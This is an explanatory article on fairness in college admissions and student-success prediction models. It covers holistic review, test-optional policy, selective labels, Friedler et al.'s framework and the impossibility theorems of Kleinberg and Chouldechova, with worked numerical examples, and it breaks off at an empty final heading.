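# Fairness in automated college admissions and student-success prediction

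## How colleges select students and predict their success

Colleges use statistical models to predict how well applicants and students will do. A model uses a college's existing records about a person, such as school grades, test scores and courses taken, to calculate a number, typically the estimated chance that the person will earn a degree or pass a course. Staff may consider this number alongside other information, or a computer system may act on it directly. All models make some mistakes, and these can affect some groups of students more than others. Fairness researchers study how to measure these differences, what causes them and what colleges can do about them.

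Colleges use these predictions in four decisions. In admission, they decide whom to offer a place. In scholarship selection, they decide who receives money for academic merit, often based on the same test scores. The COVID-19 pandemic pushed colleges to make tests optional for both admission and merit aid, according to a University of Michigan page on admissions research. In course placement, colleges decide whether a new student starts in a college-level course, usually in mathematics or English, or takes a remedial course first. In advising, staff decide which enrolled students to contact, using an early-warning system that flags those who seem likely to fail or drop out. Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues write in *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables* that predicting dropout from high school or college is perhaps the most widely scaled use of prediction in education. In an early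 model from Chicago, a human analyst combined only a pupil's attendance, behaviour and course performance in the first year of high school. Later models use machine learning and many more variables, and make predictions about millions of learners.

### Holistic review and the pressure on it

Most American colleges do little selecting. *College Admissions* (Klasik, 2025), a review of the research, reports that 21% of colleges fall in the three most competitive categories of a standard rating, and that these colleges enrol just 11% of students. According to the consultancy EducationCounsel, open-access colleges may admit anyone who meets fixed criteria such as certain courses and grades. The research institute IHEP (2026) found that nearly two-thirds of four-year colleges report some form of selective admissions, but 85% of those admit at least half of their applicants. Admission models therefore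 affect a fairly small share of students, while placement and advising matter at colleges of every kind.

Nearly all selective colleges practise holistic review, in which people read the whole application, including essays, activities and circumstances, instead of applying a formula to grades and scores. Admissions officers define the term differently. In *What are We Talking About When We Talk About Holistic Review?* (2018), Bastedo, Bowman and colleagues asked 311 officers at 174 selective colleges what it means. Half described it as reading every part of the file, 19% as getting to know the applicant as an individual, and 29% as judging achievements against the opportunities that family and school had offered. In a simulated admissions exercise, officers in this last group were more likely than the others to admit a low-income applicant from an underserved high school, provided the file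 contained good information about the school. Only 31% of the invited officers took part, so the percentages are rough. The disagreement matters for any model trained on officers' decisions, because two officers may decide differently on the same file.

Bastedo and colleagues trace the practice to the decades before the Second World War, when Harvard, Yale and Princeton began to weigh "character" and "personality" because they wanted fewer Jewish students, many of whom had strong academic records. Later, the Supreme Court gave public universities a reason to avoid formulas, since it was more willing to let colleges consider race if they did so case by case. The Court ended race-conscious admissions in 2023.

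Reading whole files takes time, and there are more files every year. Common App runs a shared application form for roughly 1,150 colleges. Its *End-of-season report, 2025–2026* (Hughes, Correa and colleagues, 2026) counted 10.79 million first-year applications from 1.53 million applicants, or 7.06 each. The total has risen 154% since 2016–17. Part of that rise comes from a 63.5% increase in membership, but the average member still receives about 55% more applications than it did then. In the latest season applications rose 6% and applicants 2%, so much of the extra reading now comes from people applying to more places. For the new season, *Will More International Students Enroll Next Year?* (Palmer, 2026) reports 913,107 domestic applicants by 1 November 2026, barely more than a year earlier. Common App covers fewer than half of four-year colleges, so its figures are limited evidence about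 the rest.

Admissions offices used to sort applicants by their scores on the SAT or ACT, the two national entrance tests. During the pandemic, most colleges stopped requiring them. The share of Common App member colleges with a test requirement fell from about 55% in 2019–20 to 4% in 2023–24, and was 5% in 2025–26. Applicants have returned to the tests faster than colleges have. In 2025–26, more applicants reported a score than did not, for the first time since 2019–20. The most prestigious universities are also reinstating the requirement. In June 2026, Columbia became the last of the eight Ivy League universities to announce that it would require scores again, starting with the 2027–28 admissions cycle (Leton, 2026, *Columbia becomes last Ivy to reinstate standardized test scores requirement post-COVID*, Columbia Spectator).

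Missing test scores are a problem for both human readers and models because applicants do not omit them at random. Hughes and colleagues found that low-income applicants and those whose parents have no bachelor's degree were less likely to report a score. Applicants also tend to send only the scores that help them. At Columbia, the median SAT score rose from 1505 among students admitted in 2019 to 1540 among admitted students who submitted a score in 2023, when only 61% did. A model trained on reported scores therefore learns from a sample that skews high. Filling in missing scores with an average may overrate applicants who withheld low scores, while treating a missing score as a bad sign penalises those who never had a good chance to take the test.

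The evidence on whether dropping tests was good policy is mixed. Klasik finds that test-optional colleges on average enrol more women, students from lower-income families and students from racial minorities. He also notes that scores can help a college spot promising applicants from poorly resourced schools.

### How a predictor is built

As applications have increased and common measures for comparing them have become fewer, some colleges and researchers have turned to machine learning to rank applicants. To build a model, developers start with past records, such as the files of 5,000 former students. From each file they take the inputs, which are the facts the model may use, such as high-school grades. They also take the label, which is the outcome they want to predict, such as whether the student graduated within six years. A fitting procedure then adjusts the weights on the inputs to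 bring the model's output as close as possible to the labels. The developers normally hold back some records and test the model on those, since a model can match the records it was fitted to and still predict poorly for new people.

Logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, shows what comes out. Take a single input, the high-school grade average on a four-point scale, and suppose that fitting gives these weights:

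z = −6 + 2 × (grade average)

score = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

An applicant with an average of 3.5 has z = 1 and a score of 73%, while one with an average of 2.5 has z = −1 and a score of 27%. Working models use many more inputs, and some replace the weighted sum with a far more flexible function, but they still produce a score for each person.

A college turns scores into decisions by setting a cut-off. With a cut-off of 50%, the college in the example would accept everybody with an average of 3.0 or more. A selective college can rarely choose its cut-off so freely. If 800 applicants reach 50% and the college has 500 places, the cut-off is the 500th-highest score. This changes each year with the strength of the pool, so somebody with the same file and the same score may be accepted one year and rejected the next.

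When places are limited, a model that only sets the order in which officers read applications may affect who gets in, even where people make every decision. In *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit*, Lee, Harvey and colleagues assume that officers add good candidates to the class as they read, so the class may be full before they reach equally good candidates further down. They base this assumption on conversations with the admissions team of one selective, engineering-focused university. The effect would be weaker in an office that read every file before making any offer.

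### Past decisions or later outcomes

Colleges use models trained on one of two kinds of label, either past admission decisions or students' later outcomes, such as first-year grades or completing a degree. Both kinds of model return a percentage, so their scores are easy to confuse. A score of 80% from the first kind means that the college's past readers would probably have admitted the applicant, but it doesn't directly measure how the applicant would do in class. Lee and colleagues note that tools for ranking applicants typically produce this first kind of score, a "predicted chance of admission".

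Models of past decisions and models of later outcomes also go wrong in different ways. When developers report that a model of past decisions is 90% accurate, they mean it agrees with past admissions readers nine times in ten. If those readers undervalued applicants from some schools or groups, a perfectly accurate model would do the same. A model of later outcomes does not depend on the readers' opinions in this way, but someone still has to choose which outcome it predicts.

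The University of California stopped using the SAT and ACT in 2020. Since then, graduation rates have risen slightly and average first-year grades have gone up, Zinshteyn (2026) reports in *The UC got rid of the SAT in admissions*. Roughly 3,000 current and former professors nevertheless want the tests back because they see more students who are weak in mathematics and writing. In November 2026, researchers told the university's regents that UCLA and Berkeley had admitted more diverse applicants without tests but that student readiness had declined, according to the Daily Bruin's *UC Regents hear research on standardized testing requirements, diversity* (2026). These findings are compatible, since students can arrive less prepared and still graduate, perhaps because the university helps them more or instructors grade more leniently. A model trained to predict graduation could therefore rank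 the same applicants quite differently from one trained to predict readiness for calculus.

Later outcomes have another weakness, which researchers call selective labels. A college sees outcomes only for the students it admits. For example, a college might admit 40 of 400 applicants with low test scores, each because of an outstanding letter from a teacher, and 32 of the 40 might graduate. If the letters are not in the data, a model fitted to these records will predict an 80% chance of graduating for all low scorers, including the 360 rejected applicants, whose letters were ordinary. The college cannot correct this prediction from its records, because those 360 studied elsewhere or not at all.

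A college sees outcomes only for the students it admits, so it learns when a student admitted on a high score fails, but not when an applicant rejected on a low score would have graduated. Past admission decisions don't have this gap because every applicant received one, which may be part of their appeal as a label. But a model trained on those decisions can only learn how application readers judged applicants.

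### Measuring errors and fairness

To avoid that problem, suppose a college admitted all 100 students in one group and waited to see who graduated. Its model had given each student one of two scores. The numbers are invented.

| Score | Students | Graduated | Did not graduate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 40% | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 40 |

The base rate is the share of the group that has the outcome, here 60%. With a cut-off of 50%, the model predicts success for the 50 students in the first row and failure for the 50 in the second. Its predictions are correct for 70 of the 100 students.

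The model wrongly predicted that ten students would succeed (false positives), which is 25% of the 40 who did not graduate. It wrongly predicted that another 20 would fail (false negatives), which is a third of the 60 who did graduate. Each rate is calculated only among students with the same actual outcome, so it measures how likely the model is to be wrong about a student with that outcome. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two kinds of error, so two groups could both have 70% accuracy while one had mostly undeserved rejections and the other mostly undeserved acceptances.

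The harm caused by a prediction error depends on the decision. In admission or scholarship selection, a student wrongly predicted to fail loses a place or money. In an early-warning system, the same error may lead only to an unneeded call from an adviser. A student whom such a system wrongly predicts to succeed is often worse off, because no adviser contacts them.

The fairness measures compare these figures across groups. Calibration requires scores to match actual graduation rates. The model is calibrated for this group because 40 of the 50 students with a score of 80% graduated, as did 20 of the 50 with a score of 40%. Calibration across groups requires this match in each of them. Statistical parity requires every group to have the same selection rate. The cut-off selects 50% of this group, so it must also select 50% of every other group, whatever its base rate. Equal error rates, also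 called equalized odds, would require every other group to have a 25% rate of wrong predictions of success and a one-third rate of wrong predictions of failure.

One version of equal error rates needs no cut-off and compares average scores among students with the same outcome. In the table, the graduates had an average score of about 67% and the others 50%. Under this version, each of these averages should be the same in every group. One score generally cannot meet all of these requirements when base rates differ.

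Two separate groups of researchers developed much of the theory. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) uses college admission as its running example. It examines what a college must assume about its data, such as that a test score reflects ability equally well in all groups, before it can call any procedure fair. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) takes the data and labels as given and examines which fairness measures a score can satisfy together. Its examples come from criminal courts, online advertising and medical testing, and it mentions school admissions only in passing. In 2018, Kleinberg and other co-authors studied colleges directly, comparing predictions of college grades from models that used a student's race with predictions from models that did not (summarised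 by Baker and colleagues).

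## Friedler et al.: fairness depends on what the data are assumed to show

Colleges look for qualities such as intelligence, diligence and grit, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers estimate grit, or perseverance towards a goal, by asking people to rate themselves in a survey. Friedler and colleagues built their framework around the difference between such a quality and its measurement. They argue that nearly all published methods for fair prediction make an unstated assumption about this difference.

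### Qualities and measurements

Friedler et al. use "construct" for the quality a college wants to know and "observed" for the measurement it has. Their 2016 paper describes a construct space, an observed space and a decision space. The 2021 journal version has four spaces, because the outcome a college wants to predict can be as hard to observe as the qualities it bases the prediction on.

| | Construct | Observed |
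|---|---|---|
| Features | What the college would like to base its decision on, such as grit | What it has on file, such as survey answers, test scores and essays |
| Decisions | What it would like to predict, such as an applicant's potential | What it can record, such as a grade average after the first year |

An ideal procedure would predict potential directly from grit, but a real model predicts a grade average from survey answers and test scores. How close it comes to the ideal depends on how well the survey answers reflect grit and how well the grade average reflects potential. Nobody can fully check either relationship, because grit and potential can't be observed directly.

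Friedler and colleagues describe what can go wrong in these steps by defining a distance between every two people, based on how much they differ for the task at hand. A measurement is faithful if it roughly preserves these distances. Its distortion is the largest change it makes to the distance between any two people. If two applicants are equally ready for college but score 75 points apart on a test, the distortion is at least 75 points.

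Group skew applies the same idea to whole groups:

group skew = distortion between groups / average distortion within groups

The numerator treats each group as a single point and measures how far the groups have moved relative to each other. The denominator measures how much the distances among members of the same group have changed. Dividing the two helps distinguish a biased test from one that is merely inaccurate, because random errors change the distances within every group and so increase the denominator as well.

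The paper calls group skew between constructs and observations "structural bias" and group skew between observations and decisions "direct discrimination". It calls a procedure non-discriminatory if there is little group skew between constructs and decisions.

### Two assumptions

Under the assumption "what you see is what you get", measurement distorts the distances between people by no more than a very small amount, such as 0.01. For admissions, this means applicants' differences on some combination of test scores and school grades closely match their differences in true ability.

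"We're all equal" is an assumption about the constructs alone. It means that individuals differ, but every group has almost the same distribution of the quality in question. The Wasserstein distance between any two groups' distributions (the least average movement needed to turn one into the other) is therefore very small. Anyone who accepts the assumption must attribute an observed gap between groups to measurement.

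Friedler and colleagues allow a second reading of "we're all equal". In this reading, the groups may differ, but the college should treat them as equal because the difference comes from circumstances outside the applicants' control, such as the quality of the neighbourhood school. Friedler and colleagues use one axiom for both readings because the mathematics is the same.

The choice also depends on the age at which a college wants to compare people. In one of the paper's examples, a college admits applicants who have reached a high level by the time they apply. Attending a poor school then counts against applicants because it left them less prepared. Another college might look for potential at birth, or want to admit applicants from different social classes at about the same rate. In either case, attending a poor school would not count against an applicant. Friedler and colleagues take this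 point from the economist John Roemer, who holds that people should be held responsible for their efforts and choices but not for chance or the circumstances of their birth. Societies disagree about how far into a person's life to keep equalizing opportunities.

The two assumptions can both be true, as they are when a test is accurate and all groups score alike. They conflict when the groups' scores differ.

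### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply to a college. Their true readiness has a mean of 1100 and a standard deviation of 150 in both groups. The test measures group A correctly but gives everyone in group B 75 points too few, so group B's scores average 1025. The college admits everyone who scores at least 1200. With Z as a standard normal variable, the admission rates are:

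group A: P(Z > (1200 − 1100) / 150) = P(Z > 0.67) ≈ 25%

group B: P(Z > (1200 − 1025) / 150) = P(Z > 1.17) ≈ 12%

The admissions office knows the scores and the two groups' admission rates, but not the applicants' readiness. If it assumes that the scores reflect readiness ("what you see is what you get"), it concludes that group B is less prepared and that the gap in rates is justified. If it assumes that the groups are equally ready, it concludes that the test has kept out about 130 qualified members of group B. On that assumption, an applicant from group B with a score of 1150 has a true readiness of 1225.

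An office that assumes the groups are equal could set separate cut-offs that give each group the same admission rate. To fill the same 374 places, it would need a cut-off of about 1233 for group A and 1158 for group B. It would then admit 187 people from each group, instead of 252 from group A and 122 from group B, so about 65 places would go to members of group B instead of members of group A.

| | Test score | Readiness if the groups are equal | Readiness if the scores are accurate |
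|---|---|---|---|
| The 65 from group A who lose a place | 1200–1233 | 1200–1233 | 1200–1233 |
| The 65 from group B who gain a place | 1158–1200 | 1233–1275 | 1158–1200 |

The same exchange therefore gives the college a better-prepared class under one assumption and a less-prepared class under the other, and the college cannot tell from the test scores alone which has happened.

The example also shows a weakness in group skew as a number. Everyone in group B loses the same 75 points, so distances within the group stay the same and the denominator is zero. Friedler and colleagues consider this case unlikely and avoid it by shifting each person at random by up to a small amount. The result then depends heavily on the size of that maximum shift, so group skew works better as a definition than as a figure a college could publish.

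### Why no mechanism suits both assumptions

A single cut-off for everybody roughly follows the principle of individual fairness, that a procedure should treat similar people similarly. Computer scientists take this principle from *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011). The paper's algorithm picks the decisions most useful to the institution, such as a university choosing its students, from all those that treat similar people similarly.

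Individual fairness works if what you see is what you get. If measurement changes the distance between two applicants by at most δ, and the model changes it by at most δ′, then applicants whose true readiness differs by ε receive decisions that differ by at most ε + δ + δ′. However, the decisions must be able to vary gradually. Friedler and colleagues prove that no procedure can meet the condition for everyone if the only decisions are to admit or reject, since with a cutoff of 1200 points, applicants scoring 1199 and 1200 receive opposite decisions. Dwork and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing people's chances of each outcome, so a college would have to run a lottery in which the odds of admission rise smoothly with the score. Such a lottery is fair only before the draw, according to lecture slides from Duke University.

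The principle also requires somebody to specify how similar any two applicants are. Dwork and colleagues call this similarity metric hypothetical and take it as given. The Duke slides note that any model, however unfair, counts as fair under some metric, and that a good metric may be harder to learn than a good model. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) weakens the requirement so that a college would need only a small random sample of similarity judgements, but it guarantees similar treatment for similar subpopulations instead of for every pair of individuals. Someone still has to make the judgements, and anyone who compares applicants by their test scores again assumes that the scores are accurate.

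Group-fairness mechanisms, such as the separate cut-offs, require similar decisions for each group as a whole. If the groups really are equal, similar decisions leave little skew between them overall, however badly the test treated one of them. But equal rates don't guarantee sensible choices within each group. A college could admit the best applicants from group A and a random selection from group B at the same rate.

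Each mechanism fails under the other's assumption. If the test is biased, a single cut-off carries the bias into the decisions. If the test is accurate, separate cut-offs treat two people with the same readiness differently. The mechanisms can also both fail. If group B is 40 points less prepared but scores 75 points lower, a single cut-off penalises its members for the 35 points that come from the test's bias, and equal admission rates ignore the real 40-point difference in preparation.

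The "impossibility" in the paper's title therefore comes from not knowing how large the bias is. A college that knew the test lowered group B's scores by 75 points could add those points back and then treat all applicants alike.

Requiring equal error rates assumes "what you see is what you get", at least for outcomes, even though it looks like a group-fairness measure. To count how many successful students a model wrongly predicted to fail, a college has to trust its records of who succeeded. *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2018) proves the connection for simple categories such as graduating or not. A model with equal error rates never predicts a larger gap between groups than really exists if the recorded outcomes are correct, but it can if they are incorrect. The theorem that several fairness measures conflict also assumes the recorded outcomes are correct.

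### Whether groups are equal or should count as equal

The two readings of "we're all equal" lead to the same cut-offs, but they differ on how well prepared the admitted students are. If the test understates group B's preparation, the 65 newcomers are better prepared than the people they replace. If group B is less prepared because of worse schools, the newcomers are less prepared than the people they replace and may need extra teaching to catch up.

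Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, object to merging these cases. They add an earlier stage, the potential people are born with, and distinguish "life's bias", which turns equal potential into unequal abilities, for example through worse schools, from measurement bias, which makes equal abilities look unequal. The natural moral rule would then require equal selection rates if, and only if, groups have the same potential and the gap between them comes from either measurement bias or unjust life's bias.

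Hertweck and colleagues reject even this rule, using two invented cases. In the first, discrimination has forced poor mothers from one group to live near polluting factories, so more of their children will have a severe disorder. A therapy before birth prevents the disorder but causes migraines. A perfectly accurate test selects more patients from that group, and forcing equal selection rates would either leave some children who need the therapy untreated or give migraines to some who don't need it. In the second case, rescue drones are sent where they can save the most lives, a crowded city where mostly one group lives, while people from the other group drown in the suburbs. Giving both groups an equal chance of rescue seems right here, even if no injustice led to where they live. Hertweck and colleagues find this case less conclusive than the first. They conclude that one must also ask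 whom a decision benefits or harms.

The therapy case applies only partly to admissions. A college place can harm a student who isn't ready for it, as Hertweck and colleagues mention. But most rejected applicants want the place, whereas a healthy child has no use for the therapy. A rejected applicant may therefore have a legitimate complaint even when the prediction is accurate.

### Whether evidence can decide

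A college cannot observe an applicant's true readiness directly, but it can find evidence for or against a particular measure of it. Friedler and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Santelices and Wilson, which found that verbal questions on the SAT work differently for African-American test-takers. Such studies compare people from different groups who have similar overall scores, and look for questions that one group gets wrong unusually often. They can detect bias in individual questions, but they would miss a bias that lowered a group's results on every question equally, because they use the overall score to decide who is comparable.

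The college can also use later grades to check whether the test understates group B's readiness. In the worked example, students from group B who were admitted with a score of 1200 have a readiness of 1275, so they should earn better grades than students from group A with the same score. If they don't, the college has some reason to doubt that the test understates group B. But grades are also a measurement, and checking one measurement against another requires trusting the second. If instructors underrate group B, or its members have to spend more hours in paid work, the expected advantage may not appear even if the test does understate their readiness.

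Friedler et al. leave this circularity unresolved. In the 2016 version, they say that an assumption can be either a belief or a strategic choice, and that designers should state which it is. In the 2021 version, they cite extensive research on structural bias in education and conclude that taking the data at face value is not reasonable in such fields. They also ask developers to settle their assumptions with subject experts and the people affected.

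This answer is a stronger argument against "what you see is what you get" than for "we're all equal". Proof that a test is biased refutes the claim that it is accurate, but does not show that the groups are equal in what the test is meant to measure. No data could refute the view that a college should treat groups as equal, because that view concerns what the college ought to do.

### Positions in between

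Yeom and Tschantz think neither assumption is likely to hold in practice. They propose a parameter α, ranging from 0 to 1, for the share of an observed gap that is real. At α = 0 the groups are equal, and at α = 1 the whole gap is real. A model passes their test if the gap in its predictions is at most α times the gap in the recorded outcomes.

One of their examples uses graduation within six years to measure success at university. For socioeconomic reasons, members of some groups may take longer but still succeed. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another graduate within six years, and half of this gap reflects a real difference in success. A fair model's predicted success rates for the two groups can then differ by at most 10 percentage points.

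Setting α too high or too low causes problems. If the college in this example insisted on equal rates, its predictions could match true success for at most 95% of students, averaged over the two groups. If it took the whole gap as real, its test would accept a model that predicted a 20-point gap, twice the true one. Yeom and Tschantz want "social research and public dialogue" to determine α. Their scale allows positions between these two extremes, but the college still has to choose a value for α without being able to measure it.

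A college can also mix assumptions across the four spaces by trusting its features and doubting its outcomes, or the reverse. According to the 2021 version, many algorithms rest on the assumptions that the input data are accurate and that the groups deserve equal results. For example, developers may train a model on unaltered test scores and then adjust its decisions until the groups' admission rates match.

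### A simulation of biased test scores

In *Bias on Demand*, Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023) simulated college admissions with artificial applicants to see what each assumption would mean for common remedies. The simulation is also a section of Baumann's doctoral thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025). Because the researchers generated the data, they knew every applicant's true skills and suitability. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and varied the strength of the bias.

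In one version, SAT scores measured skills accurately, but one group had lower skills because of past disadvantage. Without any remedy, the groups differed on every fairness measure, and the differences grew with the disadvantage. Hiding group membership from the model changed nothing, because the groups differed only in their skills.

Requiring equal admission rates closed the gap in admissions, but accuracy fell as the disadvantage grew. The groups differed more in the share of suitable applicants admitted, the share of admitted applicants who were suitable, and the share of rejected applicants who were suitable. The researchers also tried requiring the model to admit the same share of suitable applicants from each group. This did not reduce overall accuracy, and it narrowed the group differences in admission rates and in the share of unsuitable applicants admitted. But it widened the differences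 in the shares of admitted and rejected applicants who were suitable.

In the other version, the groups had equal skills, but the SAT understated the skills of one group. A model given each applicant's group could correct for this, with a slight loss of accuracy and no increase in unfairness. When the researchers withheld this information, accuracy fell further and differences between the groups appeared on every measure. This result is relevant to whether colleges should give a model the applicant's race, but it depends on correct labels, because the model could learn how many points to add back only from labels showing who was truly suitable.

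Baumann and colleagues found that the two biases leave very similar patterns in the data, though they call for different remedies. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), which reuses their generator, notes that the two are mathematically equivalent when the bias is in the labels, and represents them with a single number. In that model, a developer with only the finished dataset could not tell the two biases apart.

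Biased labels caused the most trouble. Baumann and colleagues tested them with simulated bank loans, where the repayment records understated how creditworthy women were. Most remedies failed because they equalised errors measured against the false records. A bank that checked only those records could have judged its model fair and accurate when it was neither. Equalising approval rates and hiding the applicant's sex, which don't use the recorded outcomes, did work. The researchers caution that equal approval rates worked so well because the simulated bias lowered every woman's result by the same amount. A college whose graduation records understate some students more than others could not rely on getting the same result.

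## Why one success score cannot satisfy every fairness measure

Even if a college's records are accurate, a single score usually can't satisfy every fairness measure. Kleinberg and colleagues proved this in 2016 for any score that estimates a person's chance of an outcome, such as graduating. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- Graduates have the same average score in every group.
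- Students who don't graduate have the same average score in every group.

Without calibration, the same score would mean different things in different groups, and an admissions officer would have a reason to interpret it differently by group. The other two conditions protect students who have the same outcome but belong to different groups. If future graduates in one group receive lower scores than those in another, they are at a disadvantage that their own results don't explain. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate.

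### A graduation example

Suppose two groups have 900 students each. In group A, 60% graduate, and in group B, 40% do. A calibrated model gives every student a score of either 80% or 20%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students with a score of 80% | 600 (480 graduate, 120 don't) | 300 (240 graduate, 60 don't) |
| Students with a score of 20% | 300 (60 graduate, 240 don't) | 600 (120 graduate, 480 don't) |
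| All students | 900 (540 graduate, 360 don't) | 900 (360 graduate, 540 don't) |

With a cut-off of 50%, the model is right about 80% of the students in each group. Its mistakes are of different kinds, however.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Non-graduates wrongly predicted to succeed | 120 of 360 (one third) | 60 of 540 (one ninth) |
| Graduates wrongly predicted to fail | 60 of 540 (one ninth) | 120 of 360 (one third) |
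| Average score of graduates | 73% | 60% |
| Average score of non-graduates | 40% | 27% |

In both groups, 20% of the high scorers fail to graduate. But group A has twice as many high scorers, so it has twice as many students wrongly predicted to succeed. It also has only two thirds as many non-graduates, so the share of non-graduates wrongly predicted to succeed is three times as high as in group B. A future graduate from group B is three times as likely to be rejected as one from group A.

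### The proof

The proof starts from the sum of all the scores in a group, which equals the number of graduates if the score is calibrated. In group A, the sum is 600 × 0.8 + 300 × 0.2 = 540.

Now let y be the average score of graduates and x the average score of non-graduates. The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so the sums are:

group A: 360x + 540y = 540

group B: 540x + 360y = 360

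Rearranging gives x = 1.5 × (1 − y) for group A and x = 0.67 × (1 − y) for group B. Both equations can hold only if y = 1 and x = 0, so every graduate has a score of 100% and everyone else has a score of 0%.

For a group with base rate p, the general form is:

x = p / (1 − p) × (1 − y)

The sum of the scores in each group is fixed, so any amount by which graduates' scores fall short of 100% must be added to non-graduates' scores. Group A has 1.5 graduates for every non-graduate, so each percentage point the average graduate's score falls below 100% adds 1.5 points to the average non-graduate's score. In group B, it adds only 0.67 points.

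If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and many pairs of x and y satisfy them. The college can always meet the three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as a score, but that doesn't help it choose between students. A more informative score may still fail. Suppose half of each of two groups graduates, but the college has good records for the first group, whose scores are 80% and 20%, and poor records for the second, whose members all get 50%. Both sets of scores are calibrated, yet graduates' scores average 68% in the first group and 50% in the second. Here the college can meet all three conditions only by giving everyone 50%. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that deciding whether a more useful fair score exists is NP-complete if students with identical files must get identical scores, so no known method is fast on every large case.

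The theorem covers human judgement as well as software, so an admissions officer who estimated each applicant's chance of graduating would face the same conflict. The conflict remains whether or not the model knows a student's group, and even if the college knows the exact chance of graduating for every kind of applicant file.

Statistical parity also conflicts with these conditions. A calibrated score's average in each group equals that group's base rate, here 60% in one and 40% in the other. More generally, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that when base rates differ and a college requires each measure at every possible cut-off, no informative but imperfect score satisfies any two of statistical parity, equal error rates and calibration. They note that researchers found similar conflicts between definitions of a fair educational or employment test in the 1960s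 and 1970s.

### The dispute over criminal risk scores

The modern work began with COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups.

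Both claims were correct, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how they fit together. She worked independently of Kleinberg and colleagues and studied yes-or-no predictions instead of average scores. In terms of graduation, her equation is:

rate of wrong predictions of success = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − m)

Here p is the base rate, v is the share of students predicted to succeed who do, and m is the share of graduates wrongly predicted to fail. The example has v = 0.8 in both groups:

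group A: 1.5 × 0.25 × 8/9 = 1/3

group B: 0.67 × 0.25 × 2/3 = 1/9

If v is the same in both groups but p is not, the two error rates can't both be equal across the groups, except in extreme cases such as perfect prediction. Chouldechova calls an equal v "predictive parity". It is similar to calibration but not identical, since a calibrated score with many values can have a different v in each group at a given cut-off.

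In the Florida data that ProPublica used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with predictive parity had to have unequal error rates. Chouldechova shows that this inequality can still do harm. If a high-risk label brings a longer sentence, people who would not have reoffended serve more time on average if they belong to the group with more wrong high-risk labels. She also warns that the records omit offenders the police never caught, so the true reoffending rates may differ.

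### Equal error rates with a calibrated score

A college can keep its score calibrated and still make decisions with equal error rates. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) requires calibration of the score and equal error rates only of the yes-or-no decision. This is consistent with Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, which concerns average scores.

In the graduation example, the college could randomly pick about 109 of group A's high scorers to treat as low scorers, and about 109 of group B's low scorers to treat as high scorers. To keep the scores calibrated, it would have to raise group A's low score from 20% to 36% and lower group B's high score from 80% to 64%. With a cut-off of 50%, both kinds of error would then be 27% in both groups.

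Accuracy would fall from 80% to 73%, and no other rule based on these scores could equalize error rates with higher accuracy. Of the students predicted to succeed, 80% would graduate in group A but only 64% in group B. Some students would gain or lose a place by lottery, and the college would have to know each student's group to run the lottery.

For cases where one kind of error is much more harmful, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest another compromise, keeping calibration and only one of the two conditions on average scores. This can also make the scores much less informative. Suppose the college wanted graduates to have the same average score in both groups and could not improve its predictions for group B. It would have to lower the average for group A's graduates from 73% to 60%, and the only calibrated way to do so is to give everyone in group A a score of 60%.

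### How large the gaps must be

The theorem does not make large gaps unavoidable. Matsui Smola and Smola derive an equation that, for a calibrated score, gives the size of the gaps:

base-rate gap × (1 − y + x) = weighted average of the two gaps in average scores

The term in brackets measures the score's errors in one group, and the weights are the shares of graduates and non-graduates in the other. For group A in the example, 0.20 × (0.27 + 0.40) = 0.13, which matches the 13-point gap between the groups' average scores among both graduates and non-graduates. If the base rates were 52% and 48%, the same amount of error would produce a gap of less than 3 points. Better predictions also narrow the gaps. With the original base rates and calibrated scores of 95% and 5% instead of 80% and 20%, both gaps would shrink to 4 points. So a vendor can't excuse a gap by citing the theorem if better data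 would have reduced it.

Kleinberg and colleagues' own approximate theorem is much looser. If a score meets all three conditions to within 1%, either the base rates differ by at most about 10.5 percentage points or the average score among graduates in each group is at least 89.5%. With a tolerance of 5%, these limits become 32 points and 68%, so the theorem rules out few realistic cases.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) that the theorem matters less in practice because few institutions need exact equality. They counted the combinations of error rates and predictive values that are mathematically possible when each may differ between groups by up to 5 percentage points. Many combinations were possible when base rates differed by less than 20 points. For comparison, they put the gap in high-school graduation between white students and Black and Brown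 students at roughly 10%. Gaps tend to be larger, and possible combinations fewer, when groups are defined by several characteristics, such as race and sex.

Selecting fewer people also makes the measures easier to reconcile. If the college in the example had only 315 places, it could use a lottery to admit 180 high scorers from group A and 135 from group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
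| Selected students who graduate | 80% | 80% |
| Non-graduates wrongly selected | 10% | 5% |
| Graduates wrongly rejected | 73% | 70% |

Groups A and B are now within 5 points of each other on all three measures, but mostly because the college rejects nearly everyone. A non-graduate from group A is still twice as likely to be selected as one from group B, and a tolerance stated in percentage points doesn't show that ratio.

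Bell and colleagues also tested real data, including school records. For Portuguese pupils grouped by their parents' education, with a base-rate gap of 9 points, they found selections that met all three measures when the selection included between 5% and 55% of pupils. For Ukrainian pupils taking a German examination, with a base-rate gap of 18 points between rural and urban pupils, they found no such selection of any size. The program that searched for these selections used every pupil's actual result, so a model working from grades and background data might not find them even where they exist.

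### Which measure should give way

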